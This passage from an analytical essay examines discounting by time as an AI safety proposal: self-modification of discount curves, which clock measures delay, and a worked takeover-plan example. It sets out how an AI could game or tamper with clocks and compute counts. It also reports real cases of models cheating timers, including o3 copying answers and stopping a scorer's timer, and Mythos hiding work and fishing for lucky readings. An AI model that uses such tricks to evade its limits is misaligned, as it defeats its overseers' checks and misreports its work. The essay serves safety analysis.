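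An agent doesn't need to change its preferences if it can bind its later self in other ways. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might make its later self less intelligent, poorer or worse informed. The later self might then follow the old plan, knowing that the earlier self could think more clearly, to avoid a worse mistake of its own. This strategy is risky, and it fails if the later self will face too many situations for the earlier one to foresee. Simpler methods could also work, such as starting a program on Monday that carries out Monday's plan whatever the agent thinks on Tuesday. So locking an AI's preferences doesn't rule out the patient behaviour that freezing would produce, and developers would have to watch for these commitments as well as for edits to the preferences.

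Miller and Yampolskiy also consider an AI that waits to change its discount curve until it has escaped human control, to avoid revealing that it can rewrite itself. An AI that has left its curve alone for a month may therefore be unable or unwilling to change it, or may be hiding the ability. By waiting, though, the AI lets its later selves make choices that its earlier selves would have prevented, and each new self would freeze the curve from a later date.

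The agent might also delay the rewrite because of the time it takes. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI racing to claim the resources of an expanding universe, where every nanosecond spent on its own preferences puts some of those resources out of reach forever. A more ordinary obstacle is that the rewrite reduces reward now and increases it later, and hyperbolic agents put off jobs like that. Suppose the rewrite reduces reward by 5 on the day it is done, and the agent faces the choice between 16 and 30 every day. On Monday, leaving the rewrite until Tuesday halves the weight of that reduction, a gain of 2.5, and loses only the 2 from Tuesday's choice. The agent prefers to wait until Tuesday, when the same calculation makes it prefer to wait another day. An agent that didn't foresee this second kind of switch might never do the rewrite, even though it would be worth far more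 than 5.

The last of the six reasons is that, under relativity, the agent might have no single measure of elapsed time to fix its discount curve to.

None of these obstacles gives developers much assurance. Most of them only delay the change, and binding achieves the same result by another route.

### Whether an exponential agent would keep its impatience

The exponential curve avoids this problem, and its supporters make the stronger claim that a capable AI would actively keep it. One objection is that an AI would notice it kept passing up enormous gains, much as a person notices their own weakness of will, and would treat its steep discounting as a defect to fix.

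The usual reply is that the discount is part of what the AI wants. Suppose an AI with γ = 0.65 an hour is considering raising γ to 0.99, and expects to choose soon between 10 paperclips one hour from now and 12 paperclips two hours from now. By its present weights, the 10 are worth 6.5 and the 12 only 5.1. The patient version would wait for the 12, so by those same weights the AI would lose about 1.4 paperclips by changing. Greater patience would bring it more paperclips in the long run, but its current discount gives those later paperclips little weight.

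Omohundro (2008) extended this reply to all goals, arguing that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions, the measures by which they rank outcomes. If an agent that loves books let an arsonist persuade it to love burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now wants. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different one. It might take up so much memory that deleting an unused part was worthwhile. Or the agent might gain from a change that other agents could see, such as a taste for revenge that deters attackers. Miller and Yampolskiy's argument extends this last exception, because an inconsistent agent has to deal with its own later selves much as it deals with other agents.

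*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a version of the claim that covers discounting explicitly. An agent that can replace its whole decision procedure, but does so only for a strict improvement, will change neither its utility function nor its discount. Hibbard assumes that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the discount is a constant γ at every step. With a constant discount, a replacement that was better today would also have to be better at some later step, which would contradict the agent's own choice of the best procedure at that step. For a hyperbolic agent, a replacement can be better by Monday's weights and worse by Tuesday's, so there is no contradiction and the proof fails.

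The result also depends on how the agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs that all discount exponentially and can make any change to themselves at any step.

In Everitt and colleagues' analysis, a hedonistic agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then, so its best move is to install one that gives everything the maximum score. In their example, an AI playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it do this, and then has no need to win at chess. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but plans as if its later self will follow the present plan regardless of any edits. It can't tell a harmless change from a ruinous one, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function,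 but it foresees how an edit would change its behaviour. Only this agent is safe. Everitt and colleagues prove that any version it turns itself into will act as well as the original would have, by the original's standards.

This theorem covers a change to greater patience, since the agent may adopt any new rule for choosing its actions. So the reply to the objection holds for a realistic agent. A design with the hedonistic flaw could behave differently. If it could edit its discount and scored its future using the edited value, it would have an incentive to raise γ. With rewards of at most 1 per step, raising γ from 0.65 to 0.99 would increase its highest possible total from about 2.9 to 100.

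The objection also holds for an AI whose impatience isn't part of its goals. Designers sometimes discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation. If an AI values paperclips equally whenever they come, and only its planning software discounts them, it has good reason to replace that software. An AI's owner may also remove the discount, because a patient system can do more for them, and no result about the AI's own preferences rules that out.

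### How weakly it protects later preferences

An exponential agent has no motive to remove its discount, but it has little motive to protect tomorrow's goals. Suppose an AI makes one paperclip a minute and discounts by 35% an hour. All the paperclips it will make after the first 24 hours are together worth about 0.006 of a paperclip to it now, so it would give up no more than a third of a second's work to prevent a change to its goals that takes effect in 24 hours.

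The same holds for the AIs it builds. As one forum commenter pointed out, an AI that discounts very steeply doesn't care whether its successor does too, provided the successor does the right things in its first few minutes. This still gives some protection, because the AI would object to a successor that was patient from the start and might spend its first hour gathering resources instead of making paperclips. But it would hardly object to one that made paperclips all day and became patient at midnight.

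Everitt and colleagues' theorem rules this out only for a perfect optimiser. Their realistic agent never makes a change that leaves it worse off, however slightly. Exponential weights never quite reach zero, so it would reject the midnight change to avoid losing a billionth of a paperclip. Real systems make small errors. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) works out what happens when an agent may fall short of the best plan by a small amount ε.

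A loss of δ at step t has a discounted value of γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. The agent tolerates it if that value is no more than ε, so δ can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1)

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that an agent can lose when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The tolerable loss therefore grows exponentially with time, and it grows faster when the discount is steeper. Suppose each step lasts an hour and ε is 1% of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the agent could throw away everything it originally wanted after about 19 days. With γ = 0.65, it could do so after 11 hours. Both times are about 6.6 half-lives.

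Measured by the discounted objective it started with, the agent has still lost only 1%. Tětek and colleagues point out that the deterioration matters if designers care about the agent's long-run performance and added the discount only as a means to something else. The safety proposal fits this description well, because its designers want the AI to stay impatient next month, even though the AI's own objective gives next month little weight.

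The bound describes the worst case for an agent with unlimited power to change itself. It gives no reason to expect that errors will make an AI more patient rather than merely erratic. Other kinds of imperfection are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues show that a perfect optimiser with slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factor loses no more when it can rewrite itself than when it can't. So a wrong discount factor is stable in an agent that pursues it without mistakes.

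A fixed deadline gives even less protection. The agent's weights after the deadline are exactly zero, so even a perfect optimiser has no reason to stop a successor with entirely different goals from starting work one minute later.

Weak protection of its future preferences also makes an impatient AI easy to bribe. Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products. A steeply discounting AI wouldn't have to be poor to accept such a deal. It would sell its preferences from tomorrow onwards for a hundredth of a paperclip today, and the buyer might want to make it patient.

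Developers could take advantage of the same indifference. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its goals, which would be a serious obstacle to starting with a very short half-life and lengthening it as trust grows. A hyperbolic AI could see an unlimited loss in such a correction, because it puts infinite value on an endless income. An exponential AI with a short half-life would barely react if its developers scheduled the correction for the next day. They would need to give that much notice, though, because if the same AI expected new goals within the hour, it would have about 111 paperclips at stake and would give up nearly two hours' work to keep its old goals.

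## Wall-clock time, environment steps and computation as measures of delay

An exponential agent has no motive to change its half-life, but the half-life can still change without a rewrite if its developers defined it in the wrong unit. If an AI moves to a machine that lets it act ten times as often, a half-life of 69 steps passes in a tenth of the time.

Developers can measure delay in wall-clock time, in environment steps (rounds of observing and acting) or on a compute clock, which counts the AI's operations.

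### Converting between the clocks

To convert a half-life from one clock to another, we need to know the AI's speed. At s steps per second, a half-life of n steps lasts n/s seconds. At c operations per second, a half-life of N operations lasts N/c seconds.

| Half-life | Speed | Half-life in wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|
| 69 steps (γ = 0.99) | 1 step a minute | 69 minutes |
| 69 steps (γ = 0.99) | 10 steps a second | 7 seconds |
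| 10¹⁸ operations | 10¹⁵ operations a second | 17 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 10¹² operations a second | 12 days |

In *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) give a rule for adjusting the discount factor to the length of a step. If γ is the discount for one second and each step lasts δt seconds, the discount per step should be γ^δt. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second with a discount of 0.99 per step, so its half-life is 6.9 seconds. If engineers let it act 50 times a second and keep the same discount per step, the half-life falls to 1.4 seconds. To keep it at 6.9 seconds, they have to raise the discount per step to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

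Tallec and colleagues warn that without this correction an agent becomes "increasingly short-sighted" as its steps get shorter. For the safety proposal, longer steps are the greater risk because they make the agent more patient.

OpenAI used a similar conversion for its program that played the video game Dota 2, which took a step every 0.133 seconds of game time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the program's horizon as T/(1 − γ), where T is the length of a step. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon was about 180 seconds, a half-life of about two minutes. When OpenAI resumed training with longer horizons, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes, the program won more games, although the gains got smaller.

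### Whose clock

The Dota horizon is measured in game time, which matches wall-clock time only when the game runs at normal speed. Developers who train an AI in a simulator therefore have to decide whether a simulated day counts as a day or as the minute it took to run. Under relativity, observers who move differently also measure different intervals between the same two events. Developers could settle that by choosing one frame of reference, such as the AI's own at the moment it starts, though the differences are tiny for an AI on Earth.

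Making sure the AI can track elapsed time is harder. A language model receives text, and word order doesn't show whether a reply came after a second or a week. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested this with more than 1,800 conversations in 76 scenarios, in which an agent had to decide whether to use a tool again or rely on information it already had. Even when the agents received explicit time information, their decisions didn't match people's preferences. *ChronoState* (2026) treats elapsed time as a separate input that the surrounding system has to supply. A language model agent can't discount by wall-clock time until someone gives it a reliable clock and trains it to use it.

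### What counts as a step

A language-model agent produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A turn is a complete output, such as a search query or a final answer, after which the environment responds. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes the usual training setup, in which each token is a separate action. Developers could instead count each turn or each tool call as a step. An agent that makes three tool calls in one turn would then have taken one step if turns are counted, or three if tool calls are.

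Suppose an agent finishes a job in 10 turns of 500 tokens each. At the start of the job, the result has about 90% of its full weight if γ = 0.99 per turn, but only about 10⁻²² of it if γ = 0.99 per token.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang et al., 2026) proves that the two descriptions assign the same total reward when γ = 1. Its method doesn't discount, so it doesn't need to choose a unit for discounting. An impatient AI needs a γ below 1, so its developers do have to choose one.

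If designers measure delay in tokens, γ determines how strongly the model prefers concise responses, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out. Such an agent would rather send a ten-word order that takes a year to carry out than write a long answer that is ready in a minute.

Turns better match how an agent makes progress. Ren and colleagues examined a search agent's running estimate of its eventual reward over 2,048 attempts at tasks. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in that estimate. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses separate discount factors within and between turns, so developers could set the within-turn factor to 1 and make the agent impatient only about the number of turns. But a turn can last a second or a week, depending on how long the environment takes to respond.

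### Whose computation

If we measure delay by computation, we have to decide whether to count the computation done by copies and helpers. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that it took around 10,000 agents 88 hours. Added up across all the agents, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century.

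OpenAI reports that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or about 13 million each. Tokens are a rough measure of computation. With a half-life of a million tokens, the solution was 13 half-lives away if each agent counted only its own work, and 130,000 half-lives away if each counted everyone's. With a half-life of one hour of wall-clock time, it was 88 half-lives away under either rule.

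Delegation makes it harder to decide which computation to count. An AI might rent another company's model, run an ordinary program or ask a person to do a calculation, and developers would have to decide which of these to include. They would also have to define an operation. If a better algorithm does the same thinking in a tenth of the operations, the AI can do ten times as much thinking in each half-life, even though the half-life is still the same number of operations.

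### One takeover plan on all three clocks

Suppose a takeover would take an AI 10 hours of thinking, then 90 hours of waiting for suppliers to deliver parts and factories to build what it has ordered. The takeover would yield 10³⁰ units, but the AI can have one unit now instead. It thinks at a fixed speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes one step a minute. Its developers want a half-life of one hour, which is 60 steps or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

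| Clock | Length of the plan | Half-lives | Value of the prize now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 100 hours | 100 | 0.79 |
| Steps, one a minute throughout | 6,000 steps | 100 | 0.79 |
| Steps, with the wait as a single step | 601 steps | 10 | 9.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Computation, idle during the wait | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | 10 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |

Discounting by wall-clock time is only just enough to deter the AI, because the discounted prize is worth less than the one unit it can have immediately. If the AI found a way to save 21 minutes, it would go ahead. With the compute clock, it goes ahead anyway, because the 90 hours of waiting add almost nothing to the measured delay.

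With a step clock, whether the AI accepts the plan depends on how the developers wrote the software. If the AI has to choose an action every minute, even if only to keep waiting, the plan takes 6,000 steps and the AI turns it down. If the software has a "wait until the parts arrive" action that counts as one step, the AI accepts. It also accepts if it checks once an hour, since the wait adds only 90 steps and the prize is 11.5 half-lives away.

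The result for the compute clock assumes that the AI has nothing else to do. If it spent the 90 hours on ordinary work at full speed, that work would also count as delay and the prize would again be 100 half-lives away, so the AI might prefer to stay idle.

Developers could try to fix the compute clock by shortening its half-life to six minutes of computation, which would put the prize 100 half-lives away. But a result that took an hour of thinking would then get only about 0.1% of its full weight, compared with half under wall-clock discounting. To deter a plan that consists mostly of waiting, a compute clock has to make the AI very reluctant to think.

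### The case for physical time

The person who proposed the time penalty, which deducts points for every hour an AI takes, preferred measuring physical time to counting clock ticks or operations, but called this only an intuition. Physical time passes both while the AI computes and while it acts, so penalizing it probably leaves fewer loopholes. The penalty also applies when the AI delegates work to a helper, because the AI still has to wait for the helper to finish.

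The takeover example supports the first of these arguments. Waiting made up nine-tenths of the plan, and most ways of seizing power would presumably involve slow physical or social processes. People also need hours or days to notice a problem and intervene, however fast the AI thinks, so a limit in hours is easier to compare with that time.

Wall-clock discounting has a drawback when humans want to pause the AI. Suppose they immediately switch it off for ten hours. With a half-life of one hour, every later reward loses 99.9% of its present value, so to avoid the pause, the AI would give up almost all the reward it expects. With a step clock or a compute clock, the pause adds no delay. The AI might still object if the pause made it miss an opportunity, but its impatience would give it no additional reason to object.

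This difference also affects honest work. A laboratory assistant that discounts by the hour has little reason to start an experiment that takes a week, whereas one that discounts by computation can wait for the result with almost no loss of value, for the same reason that it can wait for a takeover.

### Steps that take longer than others

Most reinforcement learning measures delay in steps because it is convenient. The program can always count the steps it has taken, so it doesn't need a separate clock, and one constant γ works throughout. In a game or simulator where every step lasts equally long, counting steps is the same as measuring wall-clock time in different units.

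The two differ when an action can last for any length of time. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, introduced "options", which let an agent treat an extended activity, such as going to lunch, as a single action. The standard model for this is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions can vary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if an option takes k basic steps, the agent multiplies the value of everything after it by γ^k. Under this rule, the single action of waiting in the takeover example would count as 5,400 steps, and the prize would again be 100 half-lives away.

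In *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, Bradtke and Duff adapted several learning algorithms to this model. If a transition takes τ units of time, they discount what follows by e^(−βτ), where β sets how impatient the agent is. When every transition takes exactly one unit, this factor is the usual constant γ.

They tested one of the algorithms on a program that sends arriving customers to one of two queues, with the goal of keeping both short. Customers arrive at random, so the time between decisions varies. With their β of 0.1, a gap of half a unit multiplies later costs by 0.95, and a gap of three units multiplies them by 0.74. A step clock would apply the same discount to both gaps. The program slowly learned something close to the best rule, which is to send each customer to the shorter queue.

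In other problems the agent decides how long to wait. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent choose a delay before each action and counts that delay in the discount. In one of its examples, with γ = 0.9, the agent waits two units before its first action and one unit before its second, and each action takes one unit. Its third action earns a reward of 10 and starts at time 5, so the reward has a weight of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If only the actions counted, the weight would be 0.9², or 0.81, however long the agent waited.

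These methods all use exponential discounting, but other curves can also be applied to duration. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) derive the equation for an optimal plan in continuous time under a general discount function. They interpret the function as the probability that the agent's task is still running. If the risk of termination is constant but unknown, that probability can follow a hyperbolic curve, because an agent that has lasted a long time will infer that the risk is low. Their agent keeps to an anchored schedule, so with a hyperbolic curve it grows more patient even though it measures time correctly.

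Changing the unit of time can also make learning harder. Tallec and colleagues found that two popular algorithms broke down when steps became very short, even with a properly converted γ. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second hardly affects the final result, so errors in the agent's estimates hide the difference between a good action and a bad one. They designed an algorithm that magnifies these small differences and copes better with short steps. Converting γ correctly specifies the right preference, but developers still need a training method that can produce an agent with that preference.

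### Discounting by computation

A clear argument for a compute clock comes from game theory. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, considers two players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. If each program simulates the other to predict its choice, neither may ever finish. An earlier version of the model avoided this by banning loops. Fortnow allows any program but multiplies a player's payoff by δ^t, where t is the number of steps the player's program takes before it moves, so a player whose program never finishes gets nothing.

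He suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², which gives a half-life of about 700 billion steps. On a machine that carries out a billion steps a second, that is nearly 12 minutes.

Fortnow illustrates this with chess, supposing a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. A perfect player would have to search so many positions that, by the time it finished, its discounted payoff would be less than the 1 it would get by resigning immediately. At Fortnow's δ, even a certain win isn't worth searching for if it takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps. The best strategy is to examine a few promising lines and stop when more searching would lower the discounted payoff, which is roughly how people and computers play.

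He also prefers a smooth discount to a hard limit on running time, which would make us happy with an answer after an hour and miserable with one after 61 minutes. With δ^t, a small overrun reduces the answer's value only slightly.

A similar discount could make an AI reluctant to use a lot of computation to outwit its developers. It would also keep the amount of thinking per half-life the same on any hardware. With a wall-clock half-life of an hour, by contrast, an AI on a machine a thousand times faster could do a thousand times as much thinking in that hour. But computation is the only source of delay in Fortnow's model, because players receive their payoffs as soon as both programs have moved. In a takeover, most of the delay may come after the AI has finished thinking.

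His paper also offers ways to count the work of copies. In the main version, each player's payoff depends only on the steps of its own program. He considers using the sum of both players' steps, or the larger of the two counts, but he doesn't want to punish one player because the other's program ran for a long time. That is a good reason to count rivals' steps separately, but an AI's copies and helpers work for the same goal. It is safer to add their steps to the AI's own, because an AI that counts only its own steps can hand them any amount of thinking without increasing its measured delay.

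### Whether a faster mind is naturally more impatient

Some people have suspected that a fast AI would discount by its own subjective time without anyone designing it to. The forum post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human and so lives through a subjective year about every 30 seconds. The post argues that slow physical projects, especially travel to other stars, would look less and less worthwhile as minds sped up, and that advanced civilisations might turn inward instead.

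An hour would be about 114 subjective years for this mind, so if it discounted by 5% per subjective year, it would give a result one hour away only 0.3% of its full weight. It would choose a takeover that took a week only if the prize were at least about 10⁴²⁷ times the immediate reward.

Several commenters replied that this treats the AI too much like a bored human, when an AI could wait as long as its goals required or sleep for a few milliseconds. One argued that a mind that thinks a million times faster may also live a million times longer in subjective terms, which should make it more willing to wait. Another suggested that an agent's natural discount rate depends more on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can predict than on how fast it thinks. The author mostly agreed, and denied meaning to tie the discount rate to subjective time.

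The commenters are right about pure time preference, because thinking quickly doesn't in itself make an agent care less about next week. A faster mind loses more by waiting if it can't do anything else in the meantime, but a mind that has ordered parts can usually work on other problems until they arrive. Its other reasons to hurry, such as rivals or the risk of shutdown, come from the outside world and mostly depend on wall-clock time.

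On the related question of how to measure wellbeing, *The Subject in Subjective Time* argues for using subjective time, so that an hour of happiness counts for more in a mind that experiences it as a year. Someone could accept this and still build a fast AI that was content to wait a century for its results. Developers who want an AI to be impatient in subjective time would therefore have to give it that preference deliberately.

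## How an AI could manipulate the clock

An impatient AI values a reward more when the clock records less delay before it. The AI can therefore gain by getting more done in each unit of recorded time, or by making the clock record less time than has passed. Developers need a separate defence against each, because a tamper-proof clock doesn't stop an AI from buying a faster computer.

### Getting more done in each unit of delay

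Under wall-clock discounting, the AI gains by running faster. Suppose the half-life is one hour and the takeover plan needs 10 hours of thinking and 90 hours of waiting. Its prize of 10³⁰ units is then 100 half-lives away and worth 0.79 units now, less than the one unit the AI could have immediately. At ten times the speed, the thinking takes one hour and the waiting still takes 90. The prize is now 91 half-lives away and worth about 400 units, so the AI chooses the takeover.

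Getting the faster machine would also take time. The plan is worthwhile to the AI if it takes less than about 99.7 hours in total, which leaves more than eight hours for finding the new hardware and moving to it. The AI would have the same motive when doing honest work, because a result that takes ten hours of thinking has 0.1% of its full weight at the old speed and half at the new one. Developers should expect an AI like this to want more computing power even if it never considers a takeover.

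Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting. *Timely Machine* (2026) similarly splits the total time today's agents take into the time they spend generating text and the time their tools take to respond. Even an infinitely fast AI would have to wait 90 hours for its takeover, so the prize could never be worth more than about 800 units. Developers could therefore base the half-life on the waiting alone, and a half-life of 54 minutes would deter the plan however fast the AI thought. But better technology can shorten the wait. If the AI found suppliers with the parts in stock and needed only 45 hours, the half-life would have to be 27 minutes.

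AI systems are already good at making software faster. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic reports that the model made code for training language models run 52 times as fast on average. This suggests that developers shouldn't treat an AI's present speed as fixed, although speeding up training code is not the same as an AI speeding up its own thinking.

On a compute clock, the AI gains by staying idle while it waits and by passing its thinking to helpers whose operations the clock doesn't count. A faster machine doesn't help, because the same thinking takes the same number of operations. Suppose the half-life is six minutes of computation, so the ten hours of thinking put the prize 100 half-lives away. Handing just over two minutes of that thinking to an uncounted helper makes the plan worthwhile, and handing over half makes the prize worth almost 10¹⁵ units.

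Counting the helpers' work would be difficult with current software. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents lack most of an operating system's protections, including quotas on resources. These agents can start sub-agents that work in parallel, and a process may keep running after the agent reports that it has stopped the task. A compute clock that relied on the agent's own list of tasks could therefore miss some of the work.

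A step clock rewards long actions. Developers could remove the action that waits for the parts to arrive and require the AI to act every minute. The AI might then write a program to act for it and run the whole program as one step. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that a file change that one tool blocks can still go through the command line. An AI might get around a ban on waiting in the same way.

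Some agents can already pace themselves well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in only 4%. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent slept after it appeared to have finished. It had been told to work for the full period, and the researchers stress that sleeping isn't evidence of evading a monitor. But a compute clock would reward an AI for sleeping, which agents already know how to do.

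Developers could close some of these gaps by adding wall-clock and compute delays together. If the half-life is one hour on the wall clock and one hour's computation at the original speed on the compute clock, the takeover is 110 half-lives away at first, 101 at ten times the speed, and never less than 100, so the AI always turns it down. Sleeping doesn't help, because the wall-clock hours still count. But honest thinking counts twice, so a result that takes an hour of thought keeps only a quarter of its weight. Developers would still have to count the helpers' computation, because if fast, uncounted helpers did all the thinking, the takeover would be only 90 half-lives away.

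### True time and the reading on the clock

Whether an AI has an incentive to falsify its clock depends on what its preferences refer to. Suppose two AIs have the same exponential curve with a half-life of one hour. One discounts by the time that really passes and uses the clock only as evidence of it, while the other discounts by whatever number the clock shows.

Now suppose both AIs have a switch that stops the clock. The true-time AI has no reason to use it. It knows that the parts for its takeover would still take 90 hours to arrive, so the prize would still be worth 0.79 units, and it would lose information it needs for planning. It should even be willing to spend resources on repairing a broken clock. The reading-based AI would use the switch immediately, because no delay counts while the clock is stopped, so the prize is worth the full 10³⁰ units.

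Stopping the clock makes the reading-based AI perfectly patient. This changes only the number that goes into the discount function, so it can happen even though an exponential agent has no motive to rewrite the function, and even if developers lock it.

This AI would gain even more by setting the clock back. An exponential weight doubles with every hour into the past, so a reward that arrived when the clock read 100 hours before the present would count about 10³⁰ times as much as one received now. The time traveller in Armstrong's example has the same incentive, but the AI needs only a false clock reading, not a time machine. Developers can remove this extra incentive by capping every weight at 1 and rejecting any reading earlier than the last, so that the AI can do no better than stop the clock.

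The true-time AI wouldn't gain by deceiving itself, because it judges a plan by its present beliefs and already knows that the altered reading would be false. But it can still be wrong about time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to predict how long a task would take them, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8. Discounting greatly magnifies such errors. If an AI expected the 100-hour takeover to take 71 hours, its prize would seem worth about 420 million units instead of 0.79. Most of the agents' predictions were too long, which would make an impatient AI more cautious, but developers can't rely on every error being in that direction.

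Agents are better at judging how long a finished task took, provided they have clues to the elapsed time. With a tool that reported it, their answers were almost exact. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2.6 for Astra and Fable 5.1. Most of the error for the two OpenAI models came from short question-answering tasks. A true-time AI with a deadline would therefore depend heavily on its clock, and would share its developers' interest in keeping that clock accurate.

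Other people could still fool the AI about the time. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accept the time a tool gives them. Developers, too, sometimes mislead agents about time. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an agent was leaving much of its time unused, so the researchers told it that it had 2,700 seconds when it had 300. An AI that learned to expect this would have good reason to distrust the clock it was given and look for another. Many of the agents in *AgentTime* already searched their own transcripts for clock readings.

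Developers would have trouble telling which of the two AIs they had trained, because both make the same choices while the clock is right. The problem resembles the one Cohen and colleagues faced with BoMAI, whose reward always matched a number in the computer's memory during normal operation. To separate true time from the clock's reading, developers would have to include training cases in which the clock is wrong and reward the AI according to the time that really passed. Even then, they would measure that time with another clock, and the AI might learn to care about that clock's reading.

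*ChronoState* feeds the number of elapsed seconds directly into a language model's internal activations instead of writing it in the prompt, then changes the number to test whether the model's choices depend on it. This would make it harder for a misleading message to change the AI's sense of time. But somebody else still supplies the number, and a model that responds to it correctly could be either kind of AI.

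### How tempting tampering is under each curve

Suppose a reading-based AI earns one unit an hour, starting an hour from now, and can try to stop its clock for a week. If it succeeds, it gains about 168 units. Under a smooth curve, the week's income counts in full, and under a deadline, the AI gets an extra week in which to earn. If it fails, its developers switch it off and it loses its honest income, which has a present value of V. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than

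V/(V + 168)

| Discounting | Value of honest income (V) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life of 1 hour | 1 | 0.6% |
| Hyperbolic, half-life of 1 hour, expecting to run for a year | 8.7 | 4.9% |
| Deadline 24 hours away | 24 | 12.5% |
| Deadline 1 hour away | 1 | 0.6% |

The steep exponential curve gives an AI the strongest incentive to tamper with the clock, because the AI has so little future reward to lose. This incentive stays constant over time, but an AI with a deadline may start tampering only as the deadline approaches.

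The curves also differ in how much a small clock error matters. Under the exponential curve, every hour the AI hides doubles the value of a later prize, and hiding 21 minutes is enough to make the 100-hour takeover worthwhile. With a deadline 24 hours away, the AI would have to hide 144 hours to gain anything from a week-long takeover, so hiding 143 would not be enough. A small clock error therefore matters much less with a deadline, unless the takeover would finish just after the deadline.

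Tampering with the clock also takes time, and an impatient AI discounts the reward for that delay. With a one-hour half-life, the exponential AI wouldn't give up its income for more than 7.4 hours to work on the clock, even if it were certain of stopping the clock for a week. For the takeover prize, it would work on the clock for almost 100 hours, because no time after the clock stopped would count as delay. A breakable clock can therefore be good enough, but defeating it has to take at least as many half-lives as developers already require a takeover to take.

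### AI systems that have interfered with timers

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how OpenAI's o3 cheated when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It copied the correct answer from the scoring system and stopped that system from measuring the real running time, so the program appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

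By METR's count, o3 cheated in 6 of 24 runs of a task of this type, either by changing the timer or by copying the answer. In another task, it cheated in all 21 runs by working out results in advance so that its script would seem very fast. Cheating of any kind occurred in 39 of 128 runs across the set of research tasks that includes these two, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a broader set of software tasks. METR thinks the difference may be partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. Asking o3 not to cheat made no difference in a small test. It planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts with or without the request.

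People occasionally do this too. METR mentions that the humans who attempt its tasks, who can earn money for good scores, sometimes start their clocks late.

More recent models have found other ways to get better times. Claude Mythos Preview moved its computation out of the part of a program that the test was timing, which Anthropic had not seen in these tests before. In a separate job, after the model had finished improving some code, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. It used random variation in the readings without touching the timer, so a reading-based AI could gain from a noisy clock even if it couldn't alter the clock.

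*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a test of programs for graphics chips, lists similar behaviour by AI agents, which hid work from the timer or replaced the functions that read it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model rewarded in training for writing fast code learned to put work where the timer didn't measure it. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for its scores, and METR takes the cheating as a sign of what o3 had learned in training. *CUDA-L1* supports that explanation by showing that a model can learn to cheat a timer during training.

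An older case is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In 2024, Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* described a system that wrote and ran its own experiments. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit instead of making its code faster. In another run, it set up a program that kept relaunching itself. But a reader who later examined the released code found that the time limit seemed to be in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit, and that nothing in the instructions forbade changing the limit.

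All these systems were pursuing scores, and nobody had given them a preference for sooner results. They provide little evidence about an AI that discounts true time but much better evidence about a reading-based AI, because in each case a good result depended on a measured time or a time limit, and the system changed the measurement or the limit.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention behaviour closer to that of a true-time AI with a deadline. A public investigation in 2026 reported that agents, believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs, had used an external signal to find out when their runs would end. An AI would want this information whether it meant to use its remaining time well or to extend it.

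### Clocks that are hard to alter

Researchers who time AI programs increasingly keep the timer where the programs can't tamper with it. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer in a separate process that the program under test can't modify. In *AgentTime*, a supervisor outside the agent's container starts a timer when it delivers the task and stops it when the session ends. The agent can check the time, but it can't see or change the official record.

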